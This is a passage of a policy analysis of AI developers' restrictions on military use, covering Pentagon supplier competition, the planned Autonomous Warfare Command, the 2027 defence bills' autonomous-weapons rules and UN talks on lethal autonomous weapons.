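The other five companies probably accepted something close to "any lawful use", though a phrase in a press release is weaker evidence than a contract, and they may have negotiated limits that outsiders cannot see. Hegseth had demanded such wording in his January memo, and the Department had just excluded the one developer that refused it. The announcement also praised developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities", which describes a supplier without restrictions.

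### When a rival supplies what one company refuses

The Pentagon said the seven agreements would prevent "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on a single supplier. Having more suppliers also makes a company's restriction less likely to prevent a military use, since the Pentagon needs only one supplier to allow that use.

Suppose each of seven suppliers has an 80 per cent chance of keeping a particular restriction, and each decides independently. The chance that all seven keep it is 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21 per cent. The table gives results for other assumptions. These figures are invented to show how strong this effect can be, and do not estimate how any real company would behave.

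| Chance that each supplier holds | One supplier | Four suppliers | Seven suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 41% | 21% |
| 90% | 90% | 66% | 48% |
| 95% | 95% | 81% | 70% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 93% |

When Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the classified networks, the single-supplier figure applied. Adding six suppliers would lower the chance that every supplier keeps its restrictions from 80 to 21 per cent, even if each company remained as likely to keep them as before.

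Companies do not decide independently. If all seven always made the same choice, the restriction would hold 80 per cent of the time, so a joint commitment would be much more effective than seven separate ones. But a company that sees a competitor give way has less reason to hold out, which lowers the chance that the restriction holds. The calculation also assumes that any of the seven models could do the job. The Pentagon chose these seven companies, probably on condition that they accept its terms, so the outcome for the uses it cared about most was largely settled before the announcement.

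Competition explains why Anthropic's refusal mostly moved the work to its rivals and why Google's departure did not end Maven, which the Pentagon now runs on Palantir's software.

Competition only partly explains why companies abandon their own rules. Google kept its ban for more than six years while competitors took defence work. OpenAI deleted its ban in early 2024, when it had the best-known language model and, as far as the public knew, little competition for military customers. Competition probably made both bans more expensive to keep, but something else must have affected the timing.

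### When the military depends on a system

Project Maven was still at an early stage in 2018, and the Pentagon let Google leave with little dispute. In 2026 Claude was already on classified systems and reportedly being used in a war, and the Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic to keep supplying it. The contrast suggests that a supplier's ordinary refusal can lead to a confrontation when the military depends on its system. But these are only two cases, and the officials in charge had also changed.

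The Department no longer depends on one company, but it seems to be growing more dependent on AI in general. PYMNTS reports that 1.3 million of the Department's personnel used GenAI.mil in its first five months, writing tens of millions of prompts and deploying hundreds of thousands of agents. With seven suppliers, the military can come to need AI without needing any particular company, which leaves each supplier with little bargaining power.

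The military has also adopted the tools before formally assessing them. Last year's defence act required the Pentagon to create a standard framework for assessing its AI models. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence bill, note that the framework is not due until June 2027 and the Department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. By then GenAI.mil will have been running for about two years, and an official who finds a serious problem with a model will have to take it away from people who use it every day.

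The requirement covers systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. For example, a targeting tool for a small classified planning cell could fall below the threshold.

### When the restricted use shrinks

Much of the change in OpenAI's restrictions came from narrower definitions. The company could say in 2023, 2024 and 2026 that it had a rule about military use, but each rule covered less than the one before. Google's public statements changed similarly, from a ban on weapons in 2018 to advisory wording on autonomous weapons.

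A company may find a vague military ban easier to defend and enforce if it narrows the ban to the uses it actually fears. A ban on all military use also stops an army from using a model to plan disaster relief or translate a manual, and few people who worry about AI weapons object to those uses. OpenAI's deletion in 2024 can be justified on these grounds. The 2026 clause is harder to justify because it also depends on what other rules require.

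Governments can also narrow a restriction, for example by revising a directive that a company's clause relies on. At United Nations talks in March, the US delegation also resisted stricter terms. It opposed the phrase "human control" and reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care" instead, which other delegations rejected as too weak.

### When systems improve

There is little sign that improving reliability led to any of these changes, though it ought to be the best reason to lift a restriction. OpenAI explained its 2024 change by citing useful work that its old policy ruled out, and Google explained its 2025 change by citing competition between countries. Anthropic, which relied most on unreliability to justify its weapons limit, has kept it.

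Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports congressional oversight of AI that helps plan missions and choose targets. He told *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, in "Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning", that the difficulty would be "loosening the restrictions in a timely fashion" as the technology improves. This is a fair concern, because a rule can easily outlast the problem it addressed if it doesn't include a test for when to loosen it.

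Better systems have probably had a larger effect by increasing the sales a company gives up when it restricts military use. A ban costs a company nothing if armies have no use for its product. OpenAI deleted its ban fourteen months after it released ChatGPT, by which time a language model could summarise reports and write code well enough to interest any large organisation. Google was selling similar models when it removed its list of restricted uses. A model becomes useful to a planning staff long before it is reliable enough to choose targets alone, so companies come under pressure to lift restrictions before there is evidence to justify doing so.

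### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The military's demand for autonomous weapons is about to become more organised. Hegseth wants a new four-star headquarters, US Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring together the drone programmes now scattered across the armed services. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained the timetable that Project Agincourt's leaders issued on 30 November:

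- by 4 December 2026, send guidance to the forces and tell the services to create career fields for robotics
- by 31 December, confer with Congress on the command's powers to buy equipment and manage personnel
- by 7 January 2027, send President Trump a nominee for commander
- by 1 October 2027, reach initial operating capability.

A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo says the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass legislation. The memo tasks the command with rapidly building cheap unmanned weapons and "winning the cost exchange", or spending less on each weapon than the enemy spends to stop it. A buyer with that mission will probably prefer suppliers that do not ask for a person to approve every target.

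Funding is much less certain than the timetable. The administration requested $53.6 billion to expand drone production (MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*) through a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. The Senate's regular spending bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. Democrats won both chambers in November, and the White House budget director, Russell Vought, has since acknowledged that the reconciliation bill is probably dead (Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*). One analyst expects the drone effort to get a "fraction" of the request, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone, although autonomous equipment has support in both parties.

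Even $6.2 billion is 31 times the $200 million ceiling on each of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI developers. Most of that money would go to drone makers rather than to companies like OpenAI. The American drone makers that have spoken publicly already let the government set the limits.

The reconciliation request also included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. This matters more for model developers, because if the Pentagon owned the servers, OpenAI could find it much harder to control its filters or cut off a forbidden use.

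### Restrictions that held

A few restrictions have survived or become stricter. Google withdrew from the voice-control drone challenge a year after it deleted its public ban. It had not signed anything, so leaving was easy, and its own staff could make the decision.

The Department had already said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, so the Department gave up little, at least on paper, when OpenAI tightened its surveillance wording. OpenAI did not tighten its weapons clause, although critics attacked that too.

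Microsoft was able to cut off an Israeli military unit because Microsoft ran the servers and a newspaper had published specific evidence. Anthropic also kept its restrictions, helped by having a large business outside defence, but it lost the Pentagon as a customer. Its refusal kept Claude out of the Pentagon's new contracts but did not bar the Pentagon from the two uses Anthropic had forbidden.

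Suppliers had more success when companies across the industry objected to the General Services Administration's draft clause and the agency dropped its ban on refusals. The agency was not fighting a war and could wait, so the Pentagon might not have given way to the same pressure. The episode still fits the calculation above, in which companies that act together are much harder to replace than companies that act alone.

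### The defence bills for 2027

A law would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model. It would also narrow contracts already signed with an "any lawful use" clause, because the supplier would no longer have to allow uses that Congress forbids.

Both chambers of Congress have put rules on autonomous weapons into their versions of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Basumallik and colleagues and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describe how the two approaches differ.

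| Subject | House committee's text | Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The Pentagon must update its own policy within a year | Congress writes the requirements into law |
| People | Procedures must identify who authorises, supervises and ends a use of force | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", plus operator supervision, a way to intervene or stop, and manual control as a fail-safe |
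| Software that proposes targets | The updated policy must cover planning, target development and recommendations to attack | Systems must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| Failures | A programme to report and fix AI incidents | A repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |

Directive 3000.09 leaves out most software that only advises an officer. The House text would close this gap, which matters for restrictions like Anthropic's. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planners in the Iran war had asked AI which targets to attack, what to attack them with and how to carry out the strikes. Specialists used to check one another's work on such decisions, and Clark doubts that anyone can see how the software reaches its answers.

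The Senate text is more detailed, but it accepts autonomous weapons in principle and urges the Pentagon to use more of them, so it would not turn Anthropic's weapons limit into law. It comes closer on surveillance, since it would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association notes that other Democratic proposals protect Americans from surveillance more specifically.

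The Senate text would also ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Members of both parties proposed such a ban in 2023. It is probably the easiest restriction to agree on because hardly anyone wants AI to make that decision. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would go further and ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the committee left out that provision.

The Senate text would leave "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined, although its list of required features narrows the meaning. A weapon that nobody could supervise or stop would apparently break the law even if a commander had judged its use appropriate. That could be a problem for drones that must work while an enemy jams their radio links. Basumallik and colleagues observe that the text does not mention the Directive's waiver for urgent military need, so it is unclear whether the waiver would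 survive. They suggest that detailed rules should expire after one or two years, so that Congress would have to revisit them as the systems change. An expiry date would address Bender's worry about outdated limits, but it would also give the Pentagon regular chances to argue for weaker ones.

Several senators introduced related bills in June. Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* would set requirements for human judgment in autonomous weapons, and the committee adopted substantial parts of it. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act* deals with design and safety and also covers semi-autonomous weapons. The committee's text mostly follows a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the draft. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI but has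 not specified which uses it means.

None of this is law yet. The House passed its bill on 22 July, almost entirely with Republican votes. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, 50 to 46. Democrats opposed starting because of the war with Iran and the size of the budget, not the autonomy rules (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). An analyst cited by Banner and Backbone expects the bill to slip into early 2027. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and if Democrats have a majority then, they would write the next version.

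### The United Nations talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule. Their review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

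The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Improvements in the systems would weaken its objection to unpredictable weapons but not to weapons that target people.

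A March draft of the experts' working definition describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A model in a data centre that picks targets for a drone could well count as one of the components. If the definition survived, companies that rely on keeping their models in the cloud, such as OpenAI, could not easily argue that a model was outside the weapon because it ran somewhere else.

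Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one without the consensus rule. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiations. Governments that could not get a ban on landmines under the 1980 convention negotiated one separately in 1997, and the United States and Russia never joined it. The same two countries would probably stay out of an autonomous-weapons treaty made that way. The treaty would apply to companies only through the laws of the states that signed, so if Germany joined, Helsing might have to follow rules that did not apply to Anduril.
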